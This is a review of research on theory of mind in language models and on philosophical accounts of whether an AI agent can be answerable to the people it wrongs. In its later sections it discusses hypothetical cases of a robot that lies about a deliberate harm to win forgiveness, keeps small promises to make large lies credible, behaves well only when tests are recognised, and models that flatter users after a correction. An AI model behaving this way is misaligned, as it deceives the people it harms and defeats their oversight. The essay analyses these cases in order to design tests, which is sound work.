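In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) reran the SimpleToM questions on three fairly small open models. Llama-3.1-8B recognised the character's mental state 99.4 per cent of the time, but it correctly predicted her behaviour only 28.9 per cent of the time and got only 26.2 per cent of the judgement questions right. Its overall score of 51.5 per cent hides this difference. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would have scored about 50 per cent. The behaviour and judgement scores are far below that, which suggests a consistent mistake, such as predicting that the shopper will put the milk back because it is in fact sour.

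Saxena and colleagues then tried to find out whether the model couldn't apply the belief or just wasn't applying it. Reminding it of the character's mental state raised its behaviour score to 63.2 per cent, so a tester should ask about belief and behaviour in separate conversations. Showing it examples from similar stories, with answers, raised the behaviour score to 66.0 per cent, but its judgement score fell to 14.0, so better prediction doesn't guarantee better judgement. Saxena and colleagues also point out that improving with help doesn't prove the model already had all the knowledge it needed.

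These are not among the strongest models of 2026. *CoMMET* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on illustrated stories based on a test for children. A model gets credit for a story only if it answers every question about the story correctly. The table shows the percentage of stories that people and models got right from the text alone.

| | Belief | Moral reasoning about belief and knowledge |
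|---|---|---|
| People | 84 | 67 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98 | 90 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96 | 69 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 93 | 76 |
| GPT-4o | 92 | 49 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 61 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 74 | 2 |

All the models did worse on the moral stories than on the belief stories, but for Claude Opus 4.7 the difference was only 8 points. The weakness that SimpleToM found in older models may be much smaller in the best recent ones. But the two columns are based on different stories, so we can't tell from them how much of the difference comes from models failing to use a belief.

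CoMMET also confirms or corrects some of a model's answers before asking the next question. In one story, Leo asks his mother for a red race car and then changes his mind, but she doesn't hear him. If the model correctly says that she thinks he still wants the car, the test tells it that it is right. This feedback makes sense in a conversation with a child, but it gives the model the kind of reminder that helped Llama so much, so the scores may overstate how well the model would use a belief unprompted.

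The comparison with people needs care too. On the stories about second-order beliefs and desires, people scored only 25 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 57 per cent without pictures and 29 per cent with them. Answers had to include explanations, so the marking may have been strict. The stories still test something close to what an apology requires. In one, Leo is surprised by his present because he didn't realise his mother had misunderstood what he wanted.

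### Answering about characters and adapting to a partner

A model can answer every question about Leo and his mother without interacting with either of them. Ma and colleagues objected that most benchmarks likewise make the model only an observer. They also warned that training data may contain the tests, and that models can exploit patterns in the wording. *Theory Trace Card* (2026) argues that false-belief benchmarks can measure reasoning about beliefs without testing the assumption that a model would use the result to guide its behaviour.

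van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn (2025), in *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI*, give evidence that the observer's role makes the task easier. In a study by Hou and colleagues, even advanced models of the time, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, did much worse when they had to take the point of view of someone in the situation. Their performance improved when the researchers rewrote the same situation as a third-person story. Novels and online forums describe other people's affairs at length, so models may have had plenty of practice at this.

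Supporters of benchmarks can reply that stories let a tester control what each character knows and find the stage at which a model fails. Critics are right that these story tests don't show how the model would treat a partner, but newer tests have begun to measure that.

Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, had pairs of players choose the same word from a list without communicating. Suppose one player is a baker and the other a blacksmith, and the words are "dough", "anvil", "heat" and "time". The best choice depends on what they know about each other:

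- If each knows the other's job, both should choose "heat", which relates to both.
- If only the baker knows the other's job, and both are aware of this, they should choose "anvil". The blacksmith has no reason to think of dough, and the baker can work that out.
- If neither knows the other's job, they should choose "time", which has no special connection with either.

The design is matched because only the players' knowledge changes between conditions. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice almost every time in the first two conditions. In the second, where only one player knew both jobs, most of the other 13 models made that choice in only about 20 to 30 per cent of games, usually because the player who knew both jobs didn't allow for the other's ignorance. When neither player knew the other's job, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless it was prompted to think about who the other player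 was and what they knew.

Rocca and colleagues work at Google, and they used Gemini 3.1 Pro to write the scenarios and grade the models' reasoning. That is a reason to repeat the test with scenarios from another source, though it doesn't explain away the other models' mistakes. Each game is also a single choice, so the players can't learn from each other's responses.

In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used repeated games in which a player has to adapt. In one, the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer is a program that responds to what the employee seems to expect. GPT-5 averaged 26.6 points a round, not significantly different from what people earned. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, it adjusted how many steps ahead it reasoned to suit each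 opponent's sophistication, and did better than people.

These results are evidence against the claim that language models can only describe other minds from outside. But a system can do well in a game without an accurate model of its opponent. When Sohail and colleagues told models to predict the employer's choice before making their own, Gemini 2.0 Flash's score rose from 14.2 to 22.4 points a round, even though its predictions were worse than chance. Testers should therefore measure the accuracy of a system's predictions as well as its game score.

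No one in these games makes a promise or a complaint. *Understanding Mental States to Guide Social Influence in Multi-Person Group Dialogue* (2026) comes closer to conversation by testing whether models choose supportive things to say as people's mental states change. But the goal there is to steer people towards a desired social outcome, which is different from answering a claim. A robot might skilfully calm the tower's owner without admitting that it knocked his tower down.

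A tester can turn the telephone story into an exchange by having the system play the robot and the operator speak to it. After the robot explains her colleague's mistake, the owner calls her and says he is keeping the tower. If she repeats the order, the robot should stop explaining the mistake and object that she now knows whose tower it is. In a matched version, the owner calls someone else and the operator doesn't hear the call, so the robot should keep treating her as mistaken. Only a robot that keeps track of what she has heard will reply correctly in both versions.

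### Whether moral judgements follow intention and belief

Most studies of models' moral judgements test the third stage by comparing those judgements with people's. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024) tested GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 on ten scenarios in which someone's action causes harm. Like people, GPT-4 called the action less permissible, and the harm more intentional, when the harm was a means to an end or would not have happened anyway. The two models agreed more about whether an act was permissible (their ratings correlated at 0.63) than about what the agent had intended (0.30).

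Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, tested 32 models on a much larger set of 7,639 questions. Many of their stories vary whether someone acted intentionally and freely, could have foreseen and prevented the outcome, and had a duty to prevent it. In one, a general orders a platoon leader to have one of two abandoned buildings shelled and lets him choose which. The platoon leader chooses building A even though he knows workers are cleaning inside it. A soldier who also knows about the workers carries out the strike, which injures them. The model rates each man's responsibility and blame from "no" to "high".

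The models' ratings partly agreed with human ones, and larger models generally agreed more. Yu and colleagues also found that they could decode some of these factors from the models' activations, and that changing them shifted the verdicts in the directions psychologists would expect. But the human ratings came from two psychology experts, and the benchmark kept only the questions on which they agreed. A model could therefore score well and still handle disputed cases badly.

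A model that matches people's moral verdicts may still attribute different motives. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) asked five models about a doctor who discovers fraudulent billing and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. The table shows how the average rating, on a six-point scale, changed when the doctor reported the fraud.

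| | Change in people's ratings | Range of changes in models' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Wish to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Hostile or competitive motive | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

Both people and models judged the doctor more favorably for reporting. But people also suspected more hostility and saw no greater wish to help, whereas every model judged the doctor to be more helpful. Wu and Dreher don't establish which view is correct, since the story doesn't include the doctor's motives. The difference still matters for an agent that has to reply to the doctor, because it could praise a selfless motive that nobody else saw or miss a grudge that colleagues were already complaining about.

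The wording of questions also matters at this stage. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) reports that in decisions about healthcare, models rated patients' responsibility for their behaviour much as people did, but were considerably less likely to say that anyone was at fault. A tester who asked only about responsibility would overestimate how closely the models matched people, and one who asked only about fault might conclude that the models hadn't understood the case. It is worth asking both questions and then checking what the system does.

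Verdicts can also change when the story is reworded. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), models decided who was at fault in stories told by one of the people involved. When the wording or framing changed, the verdict that nobody was at fault changed 54.0 per cent of the time, and the verdict that the other person was at fault changed 8.9 per cent of the time. The right verdict on a blameless mistake is the less stable one, that nobody was at fault, so the tester needs several wordings of the mistaken version in each pair.

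The same paper found that models took narrators' self-criticism as honest but grew more suspicious when narrators justified themselves. This could be a serious problem for a robot that has to listen to excuses, because an honest excuse is also self-justification. A tester can check for it with cases where the evidence shows that the operator was misled, varying only whether she says so herself. The robot shouldn't blame her more when she does.

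### Four misconceptions about implementation

Van der Meulen and colleagues criticise benchmarks and also describe four misconceptions that AI researchers, themselves included, can have when they implement theory of mind. They deliberately exaggerate each misconception and then qualify it.

People may not have a single theory-of-mind module, so an AI system's mindreading subsystem need not be a single component either. A healthcare robot may need to find out what a patient wants, see that he is moving towards an object, and notice that he is lying about his medicine. Brain studies suggest that people use many regions for such tasks, in combinations that vary with the task. Van der Meulen and colleagues propose treating theory of mind as the result of several social skills working together. A robot that detects lies about medicine therefore still needs a separate test of whether it can tell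 what patients want.

Not every social interaction requires advanced mindreading. If a colleague asks you to open the window on a hot day, you just do it. You wonder about her reasons only if you notice that she is sitting closer to it than you are. van der Meulen and colleagues recommend that AI systems likewise rely on familiar routines until something unexpected happens. They also describe a program that learned to negotiate from records of human play and did about as well as one that explicitly modelled its partner. A tester should therefore include unfamiliar cases, which a learned routine is less likely to cover, and some ordinary requests, to check whether the robot reads hidden motives into them.

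People's theory of mind tends to work better on others who are like them. Autistic people, for instance, may understand one another better than they understand non-autistic people, who may in turn have trouble understanding them. People also answer false-belief questions faster and more accurately when the characters and objects are familiar from their own culture. A robot has less in common with people than they have with one another, since it has different sensors and never needs food or water. Van der Meulen and colleagues advise designers not to make a robot seem more human than it is, and to explain to users how it interprets what they do. Testers should recruit partners and raters from different groups and report each group's results separately, because a robot could score well on average and still regularly misunderstand one group.

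The last misconception is that current systems already have theory of mind. Van der Meulen and colleagues think it goes too far to dismiss the possibility outright, because children acquire some of these abilities through language and models might too. But children's scores on standard tests are related to other milestones in their social development, and nobody has established a similar connection for language models. Their paper is a draft from early 2025, and some 2026 models have done much better on harder tests. It is still unknown whether such scores predict how a model treats people, and van der Meulen and colleagues recommend testing systems in real social settings to find out.

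### Failures and the tests that detect them

| Failure | How it shows | Test that detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Confuses the facts with the person's belief | Says in both versions that she thinks the tower is the owner's | Attribution, with credit only if both versions are right |
| Recognises a familiar puzzle | Still attributes a false belief when the bag is transparent | Small changes that remove the false belief |
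| States the belief but doesn't use it | Predicts the same action in both versions | Prediction in a fresh conversation, then again with a reminder |
| Ignores belief when it blames | Blames knowing and mistaken people about equally often | Difference in blame, with its margin of error |
| Reacts to words such as "misheard" | Blames her less for an irrelevant mistake | Pairs with an irrelevant mistake |
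| Reaches people's verdict through a different motive | Agrees about blame but not about why she acted | Separate questions about motive and blame |
| Changes its verdict with the layout or wording | Gives another answer when "Case 1" becomes "(A)" | Several wordings, labels and orders for each case |
| Distrusts honest excuses | Blames her more when she explains herself | The same evidence with and without her explanation |
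| Gives everyone the same reply | Raters can't match the replies to the stories | Blind matching of replies |
| Understands a story but not a conversation | Gets the case right as a narrator and wrong as the robot | The same pair as a story and as an exchange |
| Doesn't adapt to its partner | Keeps explaining a mistake that she has already corrected | A call in mid-conversation that she does or doesn't hear |
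| Looks for hidden motives everywhere | Questions a routine request to open a window | Ordinary requests in which nothing depends on belief |
| Understands only some kinds of people | Scores well on average but badly with one group | Separate results for each group of partners |

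## Whether modelling other minds makes an agent answerable

Suppose the soda-can robot knocks down the red tower on purpose because that is the shortest way to the far wall. When the owner comes in, the robot correctly infers that he suspects a mistake, has noticed the bad light, and will forgive it if he thinks it misjudged the colour. So it tells him that it mistook the red tower for the green one, and he forgives it.

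This robot could pass most of the tests described so far. It tracks what the owner believes about the robot's beliefs, and its record of claims correctly lists his right to have the tower left alone, but it uses all of this to escape him. An agent is answerable if other people can rightly demand an explanation or amends from it, and on Darwall's account it must be able to accept such a demand as a reason. The lying robot represents the owner's demand in detail but gives it no weight.

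### Mindreading that serves manipulation

Small changes could make Vanderelst and Winfield's ethical robot aggressive. A robot that represents beliefs carries the same risk, because an accurate model of its owner would help it deceive him as much as apologise to him.

In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Ward (2025) accepts this but still counts theory of mind as a necessary condition of being a person, along with agency and self-awareness. On this view, part of being a person is treating others as persons, which requires attributing mental states to them. Conversation also requires attributing mental states. According to the philosopher Paul Grice, a speaker who means something intends her hearer to recognise that she intends him to respond, so a system without higher-order attributions couldn't fully take part. Ward adds that the three conditions together may not be sufficient.

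An anecdote that Ward takes from Daniel Dennett shows that an agent might have a sophisticated theory of mind without being answerable for what it does. A dog scratched at the door as if it wanted to go out, and when its owner got up, it jumped into his chair. If the dog intended him to believe that it wanted to go out, it made a third-order attribution. But it may only have learned that scratching makes him leave the chair. Either way, few people would hold the dog answerable for taking it.

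A system would fail Ward's condition if it couldn't attribute beliefs about beliefs, or could do so only when a puzzle used familiar wording. In early 2025, Ward found mixed evidence on language models, whose scores depended heavily on prompts and training. The best models of 2026 have done much better on several such tests, so this condition now excludes fewer systems. Someone who complains to an agent is often asking it to examine its own aims and bring itself to change them, but Ward knew of no test for this ability, which is one part of self-awareness.

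### The dispute over psychopathy

Philosophers who doubt that understanding other minds is enough to make an agent answerable often point to psychopaths, some of whom seem to understand other people well but care little about them. These philosophers disagree about what such psychopaths lack.

Elisa Aaltola distinguishes cognitive empathy, which is representing what someone else feels, from affective empathy, which is sharing the feeling. She holds that psychopaths have plenty of cognitive empathy but little affective empathy, and that autistic people show the reverse pattern. She concludes that moral agency requires affective empathy. If she is right, a robot that is excellent at mindreading but has no feelings would, like psychopaths, lack the empathy that moral agency requires.

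*Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) offers two other explanations. Psychopaths may be moral agents who understand moral concepts but behave badly. Or they may fall short of moral agency because they have wider trouble governing themselves, which makes them respond poorly to many kinds of reasons. In neither case would the lack of shared feeling disqualify them.

Morrison, Mota and Wilhelm, in *Relationships, Authority, and Reasons*, give a third explanation, based on Darwall. They set three conditions for moral agency:

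- **Attitude.** Others can form reactive attitudes, such as resentment, towards the agent.
- **Address.** Expressing those attitudes to the agent can start a dialogue.
- **Authority.** The agent can acknowledge the moral authority of others.

Psychopaths meet the first two conditions, since people resent them and can talk to them, but on this account they fail the third. Suppose Jane tells John that he is harassing her. If he stops only because he thinks harassment is undesirable in general, he has responded to a moral consideration without acknowledging that Jane has a claim on him.

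Morrison and colleagues think that autistic people lack the usual emotional responses but still meet the authority condition, whereas Aaltola says that autistic people have strong affective empathy. These descriptions conflict, and both generalise about a very varied group, so comparing psychopaths with autistic people can't establish what psychopaths lack.

One advantage of the authority condition is that a tester can look for it in a robot. The tester could offer the robot a shortcut through the red tower in three versions of the story. In the first, the owner has asked it to keep away and will come back to check. In the second, he has asked the same thing but will never find out. In the third, he has said that he no longer minds. A robot that spares the tower only in the first version treats his claim as a warning of trouble. One that spares it in all three probably follows a rule about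 towers, regardless of who owns them. A robot that acknowledges his authority should spare the tower in the first two and treat the shortcut as permitted in the third. That pattern would be good evidence, though a robot that had learned to recognise tests could also produce it.

### Whether the agent must have feelings

Some followers of Strawson would call that evidence irrelevant. Pamela Hieronymi reads him as tying responsibility to whatever capacities ordinary members of the moral community have. If we apply her reading strictly to machines, a machine is responsible only if it is capable of reactive attitudes itself, sees other people's resentment as a demand for better treatment, and responds to it. Because emotions are part of these attitudes, a program that merely acts resentful or guilty doesn't have them. Such programs are often called weak AI, in contrast to strong AI, which would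 have an inner life. You may be annoyed with a coffee table when you bang your knee on it, but blaming it would be a mistake, and on this view so would blaming weak AI.

Such programs wouldn't become answerable just by becoming so common that they took part in most moral decisions. Small children would still be exempt from responsibility even if their number suddenly soared.

Guilt is hard to verify through conversation because a perfect imitation would look the same. Defenders of the requirement can reply that nobody can directly observe another person's guilt either. They can also borrow a principle from octopus research and attribute a humanlike capacity only when nothing else explains the behaviour. Language models rarely meet that standard when they talk about feelings, because they have learned from enormous amounts of text in which people do the same. Better evidence might be an internal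 state that functions like guilt, for instance by making the system put right a wrong that nobody has mentioned when it has nothing to gain. That would still leave open whether the state feels like anything.

Morrison and colleagues face the same objection about companies, which don't feel guilt as people do. Amy Sepinwall argues that blame works by making its target suffer guilt. David Shoemaker argues that someone who blames in anger wants the wrongdoer to feel remorse, the pain of seeing what you did from the victim's side, and that without this pain the victim can't be sure an apology is sincere. Morrison and colleagues answer that nobody can be certain of another person's sincerity either, and that we can expect at most a credible signal. A robot could give one by leaving its task to rebuild the tower and still steering clear of it a month later. This would satisfy an owner who wanted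 his claim recognised, but not one who thinks a wrongdoer ought to feel bad.

### What people actually ask of one another

Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, objects that such conditions are stricter for robots than those people apply to each other. People can usually see what others do but not why. They praise someone for helping even if he only wants to impress bystanders, and they seldom ask anyone to explain a good deed. Blame and praise also work partly by conditioning, since disapproval is unpleasant and people learn to avoid it.

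Gogoshin concludes that these practices track only the capacity to behave reliably as moral norms require, so a robot with that capacity is morally responsible. If responsibility is enough for membership of the moral community, the robot is also a member. Acting for moral reasons themselves is a higher achievement, which Gogoshin calls moral autonomy and does not expect of robots.

A long record of following norms, including in situations its designers hadn't foreseen, would then be evidence of a robot's responsibility. Frequent breaches would be evidence against it. Gogoshin leaves it to engineers to find out whether anyone can program moral norms well enough.

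Gogoshin's account seems to underestimate how much people care about motives. Participants in the sugar-and-poison experiments judged a failed poisoning more harshly than a fatal accident. Gogoshin could reply that participants were told what the person in the story believed, which people seldom know in real life. But people who don't know often ask, and many excuses serve to answer them. The account would also admit Darwall's scrupulous rule-follower, who accepts no one's right to complain. It might even admit the lying robot, if the robot broke norms rarely enough.

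Gogoshin concedes that foreseeable robots can't feel guilty or be forgiven, and that people who blame one may get no satisfaction or may use it as a scapegoat. But Gogoshin replies that an agent can be responsible even if there is never a point in blaming it. Gogoshin also argues that people already get no satisfactory answer from some human wrongdoers, such as those struggling with addiction. Society therefore needs institutions that make amends on a wrongdoer's behalf, and these could do the same for robots.

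Gogoshin also suggests that a robot could learn from people's disapproval through reinforcement learning. Morrison and colleagues' account of resentment gives a reason to doubt that training a robot this way amounts to holding it responsible. They imagine John, who finds it useful to act resentful towards a woman with a severe cognitive impairment because other people respond well when he does. Even if he feels angry, he is managing a situation and does not resent her. Similarly, someone who scolds a robot only because scolding improves it is adjusting a machine.

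### Whether it must be conscious

Semler's main target is the claim that a moral agent must be phenomenally conscious, which means that there is something it is like to be that agent. She takes four capacities that moral agency seems to require and argues that an agent could have each of them without any experience:

1. **Intentional action.** Kaitlyn's belief that Switzerland is a country leads her to pack her passport, but the belief doesn't feel like anything.
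2. **Moral concepts.** Raffaele Rodogno compares "wrong" to "red", and argues that a blind person with a colour detector would miss the links between colours and moods. Semler replies that she would still have the concept of red, and could learn that blue calms people.
3. **Responsiveness to moral reasons.** Aleks can get home quickly by a path on which he will injure a bystander, or slowly by one on which he won't. He has to notice the injury, count it against the quick path, and be able to change course because of it.
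4. **Moral understanding.** The agent can explain in its own words why an act is wrong and work out what follows in a similar case.

Carissa Véliz argues that an agent needs some experience of pleasure and pain to understand why hurting people matters. Semler answers that people understand why it is wrong to hurt an octopus even though they can't imagine what its suffering is like. She admits that these people are conscious and that no known being has moral understanding without consciousness, so her argument is partly speculative. She aims at least to make her opponents explain what experience adds to moral understanding. She also concedes that her argument won't persuade anyone whose theory of responsibility gives emotions a central role.

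A system with no sign of consciousness that correctly explained unfamiliar wrongs and acted accordingly would support her view. It would count against her view if such systems kept misjudging wrongs that depend on how things feel, such as humiliation, even after being told all the relevant facts.

Semler's four capacities don't include recognising whom an act wrongs. An agent could have all four and still treat a victim's pain as one bad state of affairs among others. Semler imagines a being with no experience that has harmed someone, can explain why the act was wrong, and offers compensation. On Darwall's account, it also matters whether the being offers compensation because the victim has a right to it. Semler notes that theories centred on relationships may be about something other than moral agency, so a follower of Darwall can accept her conclusion and still hold that answerability requires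 more. But representing a right, and acting on it because of whose right it is, doesn't obviously require experience either.

### Commitments that hold under pressure

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, proposes that an agent must be committed to a norm for people to hold it responsible for breaking that norm. A tester can check for this commitment by observing what the agent does when keeping the norm becomes harder or easier, without settling what it feels or believes. Good behaviour alone isn't the right test, since an agent held responsible for breaking a norm must have broken it.

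The tester chooses a goal and changes the system's constraints, which are facts about it that limit how well it can do, such as its memory, its time, or misleading information in its instructions. If the system changes its strategy and still does as well as the new constraints allow, it has what Fleig-Goldstein calls a meta-reflective capacity towards that goal, and therefore a commitment to it. Suppose a robot has promised to rebuild the tower by noon and one of its arms fails. If it switches to the other arm, asks for help or warns the owner that it will be late, it shows some commitment. If it keeps trying to use the broken arm, it probably had only a routine.

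This kind of test can separate agents that behave identically at first. Two vegans would both eat meat if they were starving on a desert island, but one would think this was wrong, while the other would think the rule has an exception for survival. If training improved their self-control, the first might refuse the meat, but the second would still eat it.

Fleig-Goldstein sees limited commitments in language models. GPT-3 often gave in when a user insisted that three plus three is seven, while GPT-4 stuck to six. Some image generators, asked for a room with no elephant, drew an elephant, apologised when the user complained, and drew another. Newer generators do better, but the pattern is a warning sign, because an apology doesn't answer a complaint if the system then repeats the mistake.

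A committed agent can still fail, and how others should respond depends on the kind of limitation that caused the failure. The table lists Fleig-Goldstein's three kinds of limitation with his example of a driver who misses a change in the speed limit, and applies them to the soda-can robot.

| Kind of limitation | Driver | Soda-can robot | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excusable | Was avoiding a car that was overtaking dangerously | Had no time to notice that someone had just repainted the tower | Did wrong but isn't to blame |
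| Forgivable | Was upset about work | Had time to check the colour and didn't | Is to blame but remains a competent agent |
| Competence-undermining | Was drunk, for the third time | Makes the same mistake after every correction | Loses its standing as a competent agent |

The last row is awkward because, on this account, an agent that can't improve lacks the capacity for commitment, so others may restrain it but shouldn't morally blame it. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that this means no one can be both competent and irredeemably bad. Many people would say that the worst offenders are both, and one of Semler's explanations of psychopathy allows for it.

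Commitments are also easy to have. Fleig-Goldstein agrees that a toaster would be weakly committed to toasting if it ordered more bread whenever it ran out. A system that recycles only to gain people's trust is still committed to recycling, though this serves a stronger commitment to deceiving them. The lying robot could likewise be committed to keeping small promises so that its owner will believe its large lies.

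To be answerable, then, a robot would need to be committed to giving honest answers and amends to those it wrongs. A tester could look for this commitment by making honesty harder, and checking whether the robot still admits what it did when it has a believable excuse, when the admission will mean an hour's work, and when nobody else saw. If it lies as soon as lying becomes convenient, the commitment is weak. The tester must still decide what would count as a proper answer. That is easy for a speed limit, but for an apology it requires a judgement about who owes what to whom, which the tester can't get from observing the system.

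### Companies as a test case

People already hold some agents accountable that have no human mind of their own, such as companies. In April 2017 David Dao, a 69-year-old doctor, was seriously injured when he was forcibly removed from a United Airlines flight. The airline first tried to blame him, and the public became angrier. People objected to the company's answer as well as to the injury. Morrison and colleagues ask what would have to be true of a company for such anger to be appropriate, but they don't claim that any company meets their conditions.

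The address condition requires more of a company than of a person, who can simply listen. Everyone with a complaint, or someone who represents them, must have a way to make it, and the company must have a procedure that brings complaints to the people who decide. Hiring someone to read posts on Twitter is not enough if the complaints never reach those people. A robot would fail in the same way if its language module apologised but the module that plans its route never received the complaint. A language model can take a correction into account for the rest of a conversation, but without lasting memory or an update from its developer it may repeat the mistake with the next user.

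The authority condition is harder to meet. Morrison and colleagues imagine ImpactCo, a charity that runs good schools in poor countries and whose culture puts its own survival first. It learns that a staff member has sexually abused pupils. It recognises that this is a terrible crime, weighs justice for the children against the donations it would lose, and covers up the abuse. ImpactCo can reason, choose and revise its goals. But it considers the children's claims only for their effect on its mission, so it fails the condition, much as the lying robot does.

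The reasons a company gives are one source of evidence about whether it can recognise other people's authority. If it credibly says it changed a plan because the local community asked, it may have recognised the community's authority. If it always cites profit, either it can't recognise such authority or it can and is behaving immorally. Morrison and colleagues trust observation of a company's daily decisions more than its statements, and the same caution applies to language models, which can produce a suitable reason for almost anything. To be answerable, a company must also be able to explain itself, make amends and bind itself to change. A company with a policy of always denying liability would fail this requirement, as would a robot whose developer trained it never to admit fault.

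The comparison with companies gives only limited support to the idea that artificial agents can be answerable. Morrison and colleagues' best argument that a company can consider a complaint from the other party's point of view is that its members can, and that its procedures combine their judgements. This argument doesn't extend to a robot, which has no members. An answerable agent may not need a single human mind, but companies still rely on the minds of their members, so they aren't evidence that an agent can be answerable without any human minds.

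### Who answers in the meantime

Some philosophers would rather decide how to treat machines without first settling whether they are moral agents. Gogoshin describes a proposal by Dorna Behdadi and Christian Munthe to stop that debate and ask which machines should have a place in society, and how large a place. Mark Coeckelbergh argues that people ascribe responsibility to one another on the basis of appearances, and should do the same with robots.

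A laboratory could apply the pragmatic approach by dividing the work of answering. The robot gives the tower's owner a first explanation, the company that runs the robot pays for the tower, and a named engineer corrects the fault. The arrangement works if the owner gets a true account and his tower back, and the robot hits fewer towers afterwards. It fails if a fluent apology from the robot lets the company avoid paying. Nobody needs to know what the robot feels for this to work, but the robot itself is still not answerable.

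Exchanges with such a robot would also remain lopsided. According to Coleen Macnamara, whom Gogoshin discusses, taking blame properly means feeling guilt and expressing it by making amends, so blame requires certain capacities on both sides. The owner can lose something he cares about, forgive the robot, or be hurt by a false accusation. It isn't clear that anything is at stake for the robot. Fleig-Goldstein observes that when users point out a serious mistake, language models often reply with something like "That's an excellent observation". The user is holding the model to account, but the reply only keeps the conversation pleasant. A model that could identify which of its mistakes called for an apology, and then behaved differently in later conversations, would reduce this imbalance.

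Semler points out that an agent without consciousness might have duties to others even though nobody had duties to it. That fits poorly with Darwall's account, in which people who make claims on each other recognise each other's authority. Such a robot could tell an operator, on behalf of a toy tower's owner, to leave the tower alone, but it would have no complaint of its own if the operator kicked the robot.

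Evidence that things can go well or badly for the robot itself would count against this one-sided view and create a problem for the people in charge of the robot. Ward warns that if AI systems are persons, it may be wrong to keep controlling them and fitting them to human purposes. A robot with full standing could demand an explanation for this treatment.
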